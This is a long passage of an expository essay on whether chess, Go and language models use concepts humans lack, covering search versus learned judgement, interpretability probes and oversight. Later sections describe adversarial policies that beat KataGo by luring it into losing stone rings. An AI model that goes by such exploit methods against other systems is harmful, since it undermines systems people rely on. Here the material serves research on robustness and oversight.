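*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case that language models may have concepts humans lack. It proposes that a model may use a distinction for which "no adequate concept exists within the human conceptual repertoire", and it calls the internal structure that carries this distinction a xeno-representation. People also call an AI alien because its abilities are greater or oddly uneven, because its goals or dispositions are unlike ours, or because it produces ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them. The paper sets these three senses aside, since none of them requires a concept that people can't have.

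The phrase could mean a concept that people don't have yet or one they could never have. Pierucci and colleagues introduce it as something stronger than an unfamiliar idea, but they also hope that research will lead to partial translation and, where possible, full understanding. That hope fits the first meaning, as do Kim's learnable concepts.

Researchers can locate a representation in a model without being able to say what it means. Suppose they find a pattern of activations that becomes strong during a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, a legal exception that changes how a rule reads, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the pattern might correspond to something more exact. Researchers could measure when it is active, strengthen or suppress it, and record how the model's behavior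 changes, all without a good name for it. This is encouraging for safety, because a monitor could also watch for the pattern without one.

The example is hypothetical, as are the others in the paper. Pierucci and colleagues attribute the shortage of real cases to how researchers search. Most methods, like probes, start from a human label such as "refusal" or "deception", and researchers usually judge even methods that start without labels by whether people can name the results. So we shouldn't treat the long list of familiar findings as complete, but this only explains why evidence might be missing and doesn't provide any. The proposed search also requires a candidate to recur reliably, affect the model's behavior, and remain uninterpreted after every attempt, and a candidate could meet that last condition because researchers gave up too soon.

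They support the idea with an argument from set theory. Write the network's internal state at some point as $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$, with one number per activation, and let $Z$ be the set of all possible states. A property is any subset of $Z$, so the states inside the subset have the property and the rest lack it. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or code. All such strings can go into one endless list, shortest first, so the properties they name form a list as well: $D_1, D_2, D_3, \dots$

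Now treat $Z$ as infinite and choose a different state $z^{(n)}$ for each place on the list. Let $E$ be the property such that

$$z^{(n)} \in E \quad \text{exactly when} \quad z^{(n)} \notin D_n.$$

$E$ disagrees with $D_1$ about the first state, with $D_2$ about the second, and so on, so it appears nowhere on the list. The recipe for $E$ doesn't name it in the original language, because the recipe depends on a complete account of what that language names. There are therefore more properties than finite descriptions can name. Pierucci and colleagues cite Cantor's theorem, which uses the same reasoning.

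The proof is sound, but it applies to nearly anything. A real network has finitely many states, say $N$, and therefore $2^N$ properties. Ten light switches have 1,024 states and about $10^{308}$ properties. Only about $10^{143}$ strings of up to 100 letters and spaces exist, so almost none of those properties has a description that short. Light switches have no concepts, so the proof doesn't show that a network has concepts humans lack.

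Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most subsets of states are arbitrary and represent nothing, that a finite network leaves only a gap in complexity, and that whether trained models use xeno-representations is an empirical question. One could go further. If a network stored in a file uses some property in its calculations, then the file, together with a rule for reading off the property, is a finite description of that property. Real networks therefore don't use properties that no finite description can name. But the description may be billions of symbols long and useless to a reader, so a model's concepts could still be beyond us because of their length.

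### Strategies with no short explanation

Xiu Li, a researcher at ByteDance, tries to show that length can put a strategy permanently out of reach. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, begins with Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. A mind with a maximum power $P_{\max}$ can therefore handle only a limited amount of information in a time $\Delta t$:

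$$B \approx \frac{P_{\max}}{k_B T \ln 2}\,\Delta t$$

Li postulates that this number also limits the complexity of a single step of thought. To understand a machine's move, a person has to break it into a chain of steps that each fit within the human limit. According to Li, no such chain exists if the strategy is "algorithmically irreducible". People can then check that the machine won but can never know why. Li's example is move 37.

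The numbers don't support this. At body temperature, thermodynamics limits a brain running on 20 watts to about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. A one-gigabyte network contains $8 \times 10^9$ bits, so this limit would allow a person to take in the entire network nearly a trillion times a second. People can't do that, so something other than thermodynamics must stop them.

A second problem is that Li measures complexity with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a result, however long that program takes to run. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a short program could find perfect play by examining every continuation, though it would run for far longer than the age of the universe. Perfect Go is therefore simple by this measure. It is hard for people because of the amount of computation needed to get from the rules to the best moves, which Kolmogorov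 complexity doesn't count.

A chain of small steps does exist, since Turing's clerk can follow any computation. It may be too long to finish or may not show that the move was good, but those problems differ from the one Li describes.

A strategy with no short explanation can still have a long one that people can check. Suppose a chess endgame table lists a position as a win for White in 40 moves, and no idea makes sense of the whole sequence. A clerk could still confirm the entry by finding a White move after which every Black reply leads to a position listed as a faster win, then checking those positions the same way down to checkmate. Each step is easy and the conclusion is certain, even if the clerk never learns why White wins.

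An explanation can also be short and easy to understand but impossible to check step by step. "These stones will be useful later" explains move 37 in words any player understands, but nobody can verify it that way. An overseer has a serious problem only when every explanation that would settle the matter is too long to work through. Go may contain such moves, and move 37 may be one of them, but neither its fame nor Li's argument shows this.

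### Where the positions part

Nobody in this dispute denies that the machines calculate faster and store more. Pierucci and colleagues also expect a large overlap between language models' concepts and ours, since the models learn mostly from human writing. The real disagreements are about four things:

- The role of search. If a network that examines no continuations can outplay the best humans, its advantage can't just be faster calculation during the game, although a great deal of earlier search may have gone into its training.
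- What networks represent. Finding king safety and pinned pieces inside a chess network favors the view that machines use human ideas, but only if the researchers' method could also have turned up something unfamiliar.
- Whether experts can learn what the machine knows. A successful lesson would show that something was missing and within reach. Failure is harder to interpret, because poor teaching, too little time and a true limit of the human mind would all produce it.
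- Whether validity brings understanding. A mathematician might confirm every line of a machine's proof and still not see why the theorem is true. That may be good enough for someone who only needs the theorem, but probably not for someone who has to predict what the machine will do next.

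## How much of an engine's strength comes from search

The most direct way to test how much search contributes is to turn it off and have the network choose each move from a single pass. If the program's strength came entirely from search, the network alone should play badly.

### Turning the search off in Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares the strength of the Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search. The program learned Go from the rules alone, and its final version trained for about 40 days on 29 million games against itself. In a tournament between programs, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with tree search at five seconds per move, while its neural network alone reached 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

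The bare network's 3,055 is still a strong rating. AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, was rated 3,144 with search running on 176 graphics processors. The bare network should score about 37% against it, and about 2% against the version that beat Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739. So the network alone was roughly as strong as a professional, and search made it far stronger than any human player. The comparison with humans is indirect, because the ratings come from games between programs.

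*ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, reports that doubling the search still added about 200 rating points to the finished program. Chess engines gain 30 to 50 points from a doubling. Part of the difference comes from the rating scale, because strong chess players draw so often that rating gaps are smaller in chess than in Go.

The number of positions searched is a poor guide to strength across different programs, though. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, and won their match without losing a game. AlphaZero chose better positions to examine and judged them better. Search and judgement each make the other more valuable, so no fixed share of an engine's strength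 comes from search. Switching search off shows only how much it adds to one network.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), tried to build a strong chess player that never searches. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion evaluated moves and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after a given move. The largest had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, without considering the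 opponent's replies.

The network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Memorized positions can't explain this, because it also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. What it learned from 24 years of search carried over to new positions.

The network's rating against humans comes from blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. This favors the network, because a fixed network plays no better with more time, whereas grandmasters' average error roughly halves in slow games. Against other programs on Lichess, the same network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players rarely meet, that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more, and that people resign lost positions while programs play on. Resignations would help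 the network because it was bad at finishing games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch from one winning plan to another. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues consulted Stockfish whenever the top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, so the system did use a little search.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes networks of this kind as "master" strength rather than "grandmaster". "Master" seems the safer word, because nobody had by then evaluated one at classical time limits, and the only reported games against a person outside online blitz were five against a player rated 2100.

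In a tournament between programs, Ruoss and colleagues also rationed the search of AlphaZero and of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design:

| Program | Policy output only | Value output, one ply ahead | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In the middle column, a program evaluates the position after each legal move, usually about 30 positions, and picks the best move. This adds 126 points for Leela, and tree search with about 13 times as many evaluations adds another 440. Leela's bare policy would score about 4% against Leela with tree search. The 270-million-parameter transformer reached 2299 in this tournament, while Stockfish reached 2711 at the speed used to produce the training data. Imitating Stockfish's evaluations therefore recovered much of the search's strength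 but left a gap of 412 points, and Ruoss and colleagues couldn't tell whether a larger network would close it.

Networks without search have improved since then, though not dramatically. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 2374 for a newer Leela network playing from its policy output and 2466 from its value output, compared with 2299 for the DeepMind transformer on the same scale. The policy version needs about 1/56 as much computation per move as the transformer. Miłosz and colleagues then trained this network further on games it played against itself without search, and their best version gained about 17 points.

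The new design also added more than 100 points to the full Leela engine, and versions using it finished ahead of Stockfish in several computer tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. These ratings come from a different list than the searchless ones, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

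The effect of removing search is clearest in forced checkmates. Miłosz and colleagues found that the Leela network alone solved 99.9% of puzzles with a mate in one move, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five. Training a copy only on puzzles raised its score on a large mixed set from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating in actual play by about 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence of strength in whole games.

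A contributor to the online thread *What is the strength of KataGo?* reports that the Go program KataGo, without search, once held a rank of 8 dan on the KGS server, the top of the amateur scale. The contributor expects it to become superhuman with even a little search. *Adversarial policies in Go* puts one KataGo network without search at the level of a top-100 European player. In the same paper, an opponent trained specifically against that network won all 1,000 of their games by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Both estimates are for older networks. KataGo's training site describes the series begun in May 2024 as by far the strongest for a given amount of search, so current networks probably play better without search than these estimates suggest.

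These results rule out the idea that strength is all search, but they don't show a network without search beating the best humans. A rating also averages a player's strengths and weaknesses. According to the KataGo thread, a program of professional strength makes mistakes that good amateurs can see, but makes up for them with whole-board judgment far better than a professional's. This fits AlphaGo Zero's training, in which it learned subtle opening play well before it learned ladders, the long forced chases across the board that human beginners learn almost at once. So a network without search could judge quiet positions better than any professional and still have only an ordinary professional's rating, because its human opponents can calculate and it can't.

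### How much training replaces how much search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played them against one another. A program that plays perfectly on these boards set the top of the rating scale.

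Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 rating points. Doubling it therefore adds about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three. Jones then varied the search during play from 1 position per move to 512. At constant strength, ten times more training replaced about fifteen times as much search, all the way down to a single position. If $T$ is the training computation and $S$ the computation spent on each move, equally strong programs on the 9-by-9 board lie along

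$$S \propto T^{-1.18},$$

where 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15.

If a program searches 225 positions per move, then with ten times the training it would need only 15 to play equally well. With a hundred times the training it would need 1, which means no search. This assumes the network stays the same size, since a bigger one would take more computation per position.

Jones had expected search during play to require much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. The proposed explanation is that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's answers across all the positions that might come up. Replacing search with training therefore saves compute overall only if the program will make very many moves.

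In the forum thread *is alphazero any good without the tree search*, one commenter suggests using Jones's results to estimate how much more training AlphaGo Zero's network would need, without search, to match the programs that search. If each tenfold increase in training adds 500 points, the network would need about 1.5 times the training to match AlphaGo Fan, 23 times to match the version that beat Lee Sedol, and 4,000 times to match AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online. Go on a full board may not follow the same curve as Hex on a small one, so these figures are illustrations more than forecasts. Still, they suggest that a network could become superhuman without search, given much more training.

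Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had learned some key insight, but found only smooth improvement. The pattern resembled a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins, since a player with twice as many draws also wins two times in three. This fits the view that strength comes from quantity. But many small insights would also add up to a smooth curve, so it's weak evidence against new concepts. Hex may also be unusual because its rules are very simple.

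### Look-ahead inside a single pass

So far, "without search" has meant that no code outside the network examines continuations. The network could still be doing something similar internally, with early layers working out a continuation that later layers use.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a 15-layer Leela network looks ahead. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should contain information about the rook move while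 it is still choosing the knight move.

Their main method was activation patching. They made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, chosen to alter the strong network's answer but hardly affect the weak network's. They ran the strong network on the altered position and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original position, replacing the activations of one square at one layer with the saved ones and letting the computation continue. If the network's answer got much worse, the replaced activations had contained information the answer depended on.

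They measured the damage in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct move. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's destination also matter, for obvious reasons. Of the other 61 squares, the most sensitive gave an average drop of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

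They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million similar numbers, and setting a single one in this component to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations, given the first move's destination. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. The activations therefore contain information about the third move, and the patching shows that the network uses it.

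Jenner and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiment. They chose sharp puzzles that the network had solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several, which search would require. They also couldn't describe the algorithm the network uses.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. It can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does so depends heavily on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) follows the computation in a stronger Leela network without deciding beforehand what to look for, and finds the same look-ahead as part of a longer chain of computation. In one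 position, the network's choice of a mating move also depended on whether the move stopped the opponent's threat of mate.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations from each layer of Jenner's network straight to its policy output, to see what it would play if it stopped there. Its rating was 1,117 after 12 of the 15 layers and 2,268 at the end. In thousands of puzzles, however, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked a different move first. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move.

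The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Patching gave much the same pattern as before, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But the last layers seem to favor safe moves strongly enough to override the look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. Search also corrects most of these errors. The search used to produce Leela's training data gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average.

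Without tree search, a network still does some calculation internally, where people can't see it. Its rating therefore reflects both calculation and judgement.

### Verdicts that can be unpacked and verdicts that can't

Training a network on search results teaches it to reach similar judgements quickly, with less search. The network may have worked out a line of play that justifies its move, in which case an overseer could read the line and check it. Or its judgement may be closer to an average over millions of games in which similar positions turned out well, which nobody can break down into reasons to check. A grandmaster who says "White is better here" may also be relying on either.

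The evidence that an engine's moves can be explained by lines a person can follow comes from tactical puzzles, which are designed to have a short winning line. These studies therefore used the positions where such explanations were most likely to work. The machines' advantage may also be smallest in such puzzles, since KataGo's developer says that Go programs are furthest ahead of people in quiet positions.

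A better experiment would start with positions where a network without search disagrees with strong players and a long search supports the network, half of them tactical and half quiet. Researchers would first use a probe to read out the continuation the network seems to expect. They would then change one detail so that the continuation no longer works but the position otherwise looks the same. If the network's evaluation depends on that continuation, it should change sharply. If it depends on the position's general appearance, it should hardly change. This second step is necessary because, in Sandmann's puzzles, a readout alone would have produced a sound argument for a move the network didn't play.

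Next, strong players would receive the line, with the opponent's main alternatives, and judge the final positions without an engine. A control group would get equally long lines made of other plausible moves. If only the first group comes to agree with the network's evaluation, the line contains the steps that support that evaluation.

Failure to find a line would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have missed one that was there. The experiment should therefore also measure how many positions a plain search with a simple, human-written evaluation must examine to reach the same verdict. A team could check a few hundred positions by hand, but many billions could be checked only in principle, by someone like Turing's clerk with unlimited time.

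## What researchers find inside chess and Go networks

A line of play can justify a network's move to a person only if the person and the network evaluate the final positions in similar terms. If the network rates a position highly because the enemy king is exposed, a player can look at the king and agree or disagree. Several groups have therefore examined the insides of game networks to see how closely the concepts represented there match human ones.

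### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's chess network for human concepts. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. They took some concepts from the terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation formula, such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether the position contains a fork, in which one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once.

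Each layer of the network produces 16,384 activations. For every concept, at every layer and at many stages of training, McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe. For concepts measured on a scale, it had the form

$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

where $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{c}$ the probe's estimate of the concept's value $c$. The fitting procedure penalized the total size of the weights, which pushed most of them to zero. The probe could therefore draw on only a small part of the layer and had little capacity to work out the concept for itself. They then scored it on 30,000 new positions:

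$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat{c})^2}{\sum (c-\bar{c})^2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value, so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0. As controls, they trained one probe of the same kind on the raw board and another to predict random numbers instead of the concept's values.

Researchers found many human concepts in the network. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation from the tenth layer with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Another detected whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes the threat over successive layers.

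McGrath and colleagues examined when AlphaZero came to rely on these ideas by using human concepts to predict its value output at successive stages of a million-step training run. Material, the worth of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the piece values implied by the network's output were close to the ones beginners learn.

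Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, found a similar order when he studied samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network, before seeing the measurements. He thought the 16,000-step version lost because it misjudged material, and the 32,000-step version lost because it underestimated attacks on the king.

AlphaZero's play developed differently from human chess. In the oldest recorded games, nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players broadened their choices over centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also led to different opening choices. Two of four networks answered the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, mainly with the Berlin defense, while the other two favored a more traditional reply.

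The match with human concepts was incomplete. Probes for pawn structure did worst, and a few concepts scored near zero throughout. The poor pawn results may reflect a limitation of the probe, which could use only a few activations, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, which broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern in the third layer counts the enemy pieces that can move to each square, but most patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

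Some mismatches between AlphaZero's network and Stockfish's human-written formula have causes that any club player would understand. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where it was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish plays out an exchange before it applies its formula, so the formula doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does need to account for this.

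### Features found without labels

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they had labels for, and they couldn't show that AlphaZero used them. A probe might be detecting something that often accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Changing the board doesn't settle this, because removing one concept usually alters several others. The researchers suggested changing the network's activations directly, but warned that this might put it into a state it never reaches in play.

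*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a Leela network's computation in terms of features, using methods related to the sparse autoencoder. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to one kind of thing. One group of features averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7. A black rook is on the same row, but the black knight on g7 blocks it from defending the pawn. One feature in the network marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook did defend the pawn, the network's probability for the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. So the network was using the familiar idea of a defended square to choose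 its move.

Surprisingly, a network of about grandmaster strength initially gave mate in one a probability of only 28.8%, slightly lower than that of another move. Deleting the feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the probability to 90.6%. The researchers attribute the low initial probability to the network giving too much weight to defense. The network combined ideas a beginner would know in a way no strong player would.

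Researchers also tested about 20 features against written rules. One feature, for an enemy piece that a pawn can capture, was right 97% of the time and covered 87% of such cases. Another, for a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen, was right 72% of the time but covered only 12% of cases. The network may divide that idea into finer categories than the rule does. If so, those categories could be modest machine-only concepts, which a player could probably learn.

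Researchers managed to interpret all of these features but not others, and the reason could be the network, flaws in the tools or the limits of what people notice on a chessboard. A feature may also look alien only because of how it is displayed. Monroe and colleagues applied a similar tool to Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves, and found features for forks, pins and some lesser-known patterns. Human ideas are no surprise in a network trained to imitate people, but some features that were hard to interpret from whole positions became clear once the display marked the squares where they were active.

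### Why human concepts fade in later layers

In AlphaZero, probes for threats and for the material balance did best at an early layer and much worse later. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found the same pattern in the 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search. They probed for six strategic concepts, such as control of the center and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where enemy pawns can't drive a knight away. Accuracy reached 85% in early layers but was typically between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would score 50% on a balanced test. They drew a bolder conclusion, that the network moves from human concepts to increasingly alien ones as it works towards a strong move.

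Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorized openings are useless. Experts chose and labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess were 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate on these positions, with an average drop of 7.6 points, though the abstract puts the drop at 10–20%. The researchers take this as a sign that the network had memorized patterns rather than grasped the concepts.

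I don't think either result is good evidence of alien concepts. A probe can fail at a late layer because the network has already used and discarded the information, or because it has stored the information in a form the probe can't read. McGrath and colleagues offered both explanations for the drop in AlphaZero, and pointed out that an encrypted image contains everything the original did, although nobody can see what it shows. An unfamiliar concept would be the likely explanation only if both of these fail.

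Three details of the experiment also favor the ordinary explanations:

- The most flexible of the three probes could read all the activations in a layer, including those available to the simpler probes, but it scored lowest, at 57% to 67% on standard chess. Missing information can't explain that. Too few examples might, since the standard test set has 1,500 positions in total, while McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on at least 50,000.
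- The network's input includes the move it is evaluating, and the probes read the activations for the move it chose. An early-layer probe for "advancement of the a, b and c pawns" could succeed partly by recognizing a pawn move.
- Late layers have to produce an answer. In the Leela network, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that the features that matter become concentrated on the two squares the chosen move connects, almost completely by the last layers. General facts about the position may no longer be needed there.

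The Chess960 drop is similarly ambiguous, because a probe trained on standard positions may have learned cues that occur only in them, even if the network's concept was general. Training the probe on Chess960 positions alone didn't help, but five-fold cross-validation left only 192 positions for training. A better test would be to find the activations that represent a knight outpost in standard chess, strengthen them in a Chess960 position, and see whether the network becomes more likely to move a knight to an outpost.

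The network's play drops towards amateur level in Chess960, according to Lomasov and colleagues, so much of what it learned depends on the usual starting position. That makes its knowledge narrower than a grandmaster's, but doesn't show that it uses concepts unfamiliar to humans. Schut and colleagues provide better evidence of such concepts. They found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and tried to teach some of its concepts to grandmasters.

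### How much short rules capture

If an engine's judgement consisted of a few compact ideas, someone might be able to write them out as rules. Krishnan and Martens (2022) made a preliminary attempt at readable strategies of this kind in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*. They took seven patterns from PAL, a 1992 system that learns logical rules from examples, and turned each into a rule that suggests moves. One rule, for instance, identifies moves that attack the enemy king and another piece at the same time.

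Krishnan and Martens applied the seven rules to 325,830 positions from online games and measured how much worse the suggested moves were than an engine's best moves, with the engine looking only one ply ahead. All seven rules did worse than choosing legal moves at random when Stockfish 14 evaluated the moves, but five did better than random when the evaluator was an engine that imitates beginners. They concluded that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

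The comparison may be unfair to the rules, because the score adds up the errors of up to three suggestions, while the random baseline seems to make only one. Krishnan and Martens proposed adding the rules to an engine and counting its wins, but they reported no games, so there is no Elo figure for what the rules contribute. This evidence therefore doesn't show that short, readable rules recover any of an engine's strength.

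But this is little evidence about whether an engine's knowledge could be written down. The rules came from labelled examples of standard human tactics, not from a strong network. A rule to play every available fork also doesn't identify which forks are mistakes, which is the hard part. Deep Blue showed that readable knowledge can produce strong play when there is a lot of it and a fast search catches its errors.

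### A concept that Go programs lacked

Go programs show a clear case of the opposite gap, where people have a concept that the machine lacks. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The rule is the same whether the group forms a line or a ring. Amateurs cope with both, but KataGo mishandles rings, which is how its network, playing without search, lost every game to the specially trained opponent mentioned earlier.

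Search doesn't fix the problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

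The opponent wasn't a strong Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional win virtually every game.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with an intact ring and one with the ring broken. A few groups of activations differed sharply at layer 26 but not in earlier layers. Later training against the attack changed these activations in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The error therefore seems to involve a small, identifiable part of the network.

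The weakness has still been hard to remove. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions, and later networks defended well against the original attack. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new attacker that used a larger, oblong ring. The attacker won 56% of games against a network from May 2024 that searched 65,536 positions per move.

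Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against what it found. This made attacks harder but did not stop them. The final network usually beat all the earlier attackers with a modest amount of search, but the last attacker won 42% of games even when the network searched heavily. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, though only 4% when it searched 4,096.

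People see only slight differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend. The networks learned to handle the rings they had trained on but kept failing on new ones. If a concept is knowledge that carries over to new cases, they still lacked the concept of a ring after seeing many examples. A program can therefore play better than any human and still lack an idea that amateurs have. The gap doesn't show in its rating, because ordinary opponents don't steer the game towards rings. This counts against the simplest version of the view that machines know what experts know, plus more.

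KataGo's developer suggested that the network evaluates whether a group is safe using a local calculation that fails on large groups. KataGo's type of network combines information from neighboring points, which might encourage this. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, until it reached roughly top human strength with heavy search. An attacker using rings still won 78% of games against it. They now suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself rarely faces an opponent that targets its weaknesses.

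## Whether people can learn what the engines know

The ring attack, which a Go expert learned from a program's games, was a simple idea once someone had noticed it. Learning from a machine is harder when nobody, including the researchers, knows the lesson beforehand. In 2023, Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of the world's best chess players lessons of this kind. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives the fuller results.

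### Finding a lesson nobody has named

Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's move choices, rather than from human labels as probes for known concepts do. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games and kept 3,974 positions in which the finished network and an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, chose different moves. The better choice in these positions therefore depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

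For each position, the tree search provides a line of play that AlphaZero chose and another that it examined and rejected. The method then looks for a direction in the activations along which the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations $t$ steps into the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ is the same for the rejected line, and $v$ is a list of weights. As in McGrath and colleagues' probes, keeping the total size of the weights, $\|v\|_1$, small pushes most of them to zero. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the rejected one. A direction that uses only the first activation puts the lines in the right order, 3 against 1, while one that uses only the second gets them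 backwards. The problem is convex, which means that a standard solver can't get stuck on a solution that is merely better than its neighbors. (As printed, a list of zeros would also meet the conditions, so the working version presumably required some margin.)

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For themes from a test of chess strategy, the conditions held in 92% of cases that weren't used to find the directions. Pushing the network's activations along a theme's direction could also make the network solve more puzzles on that theme, so the directions affect play.

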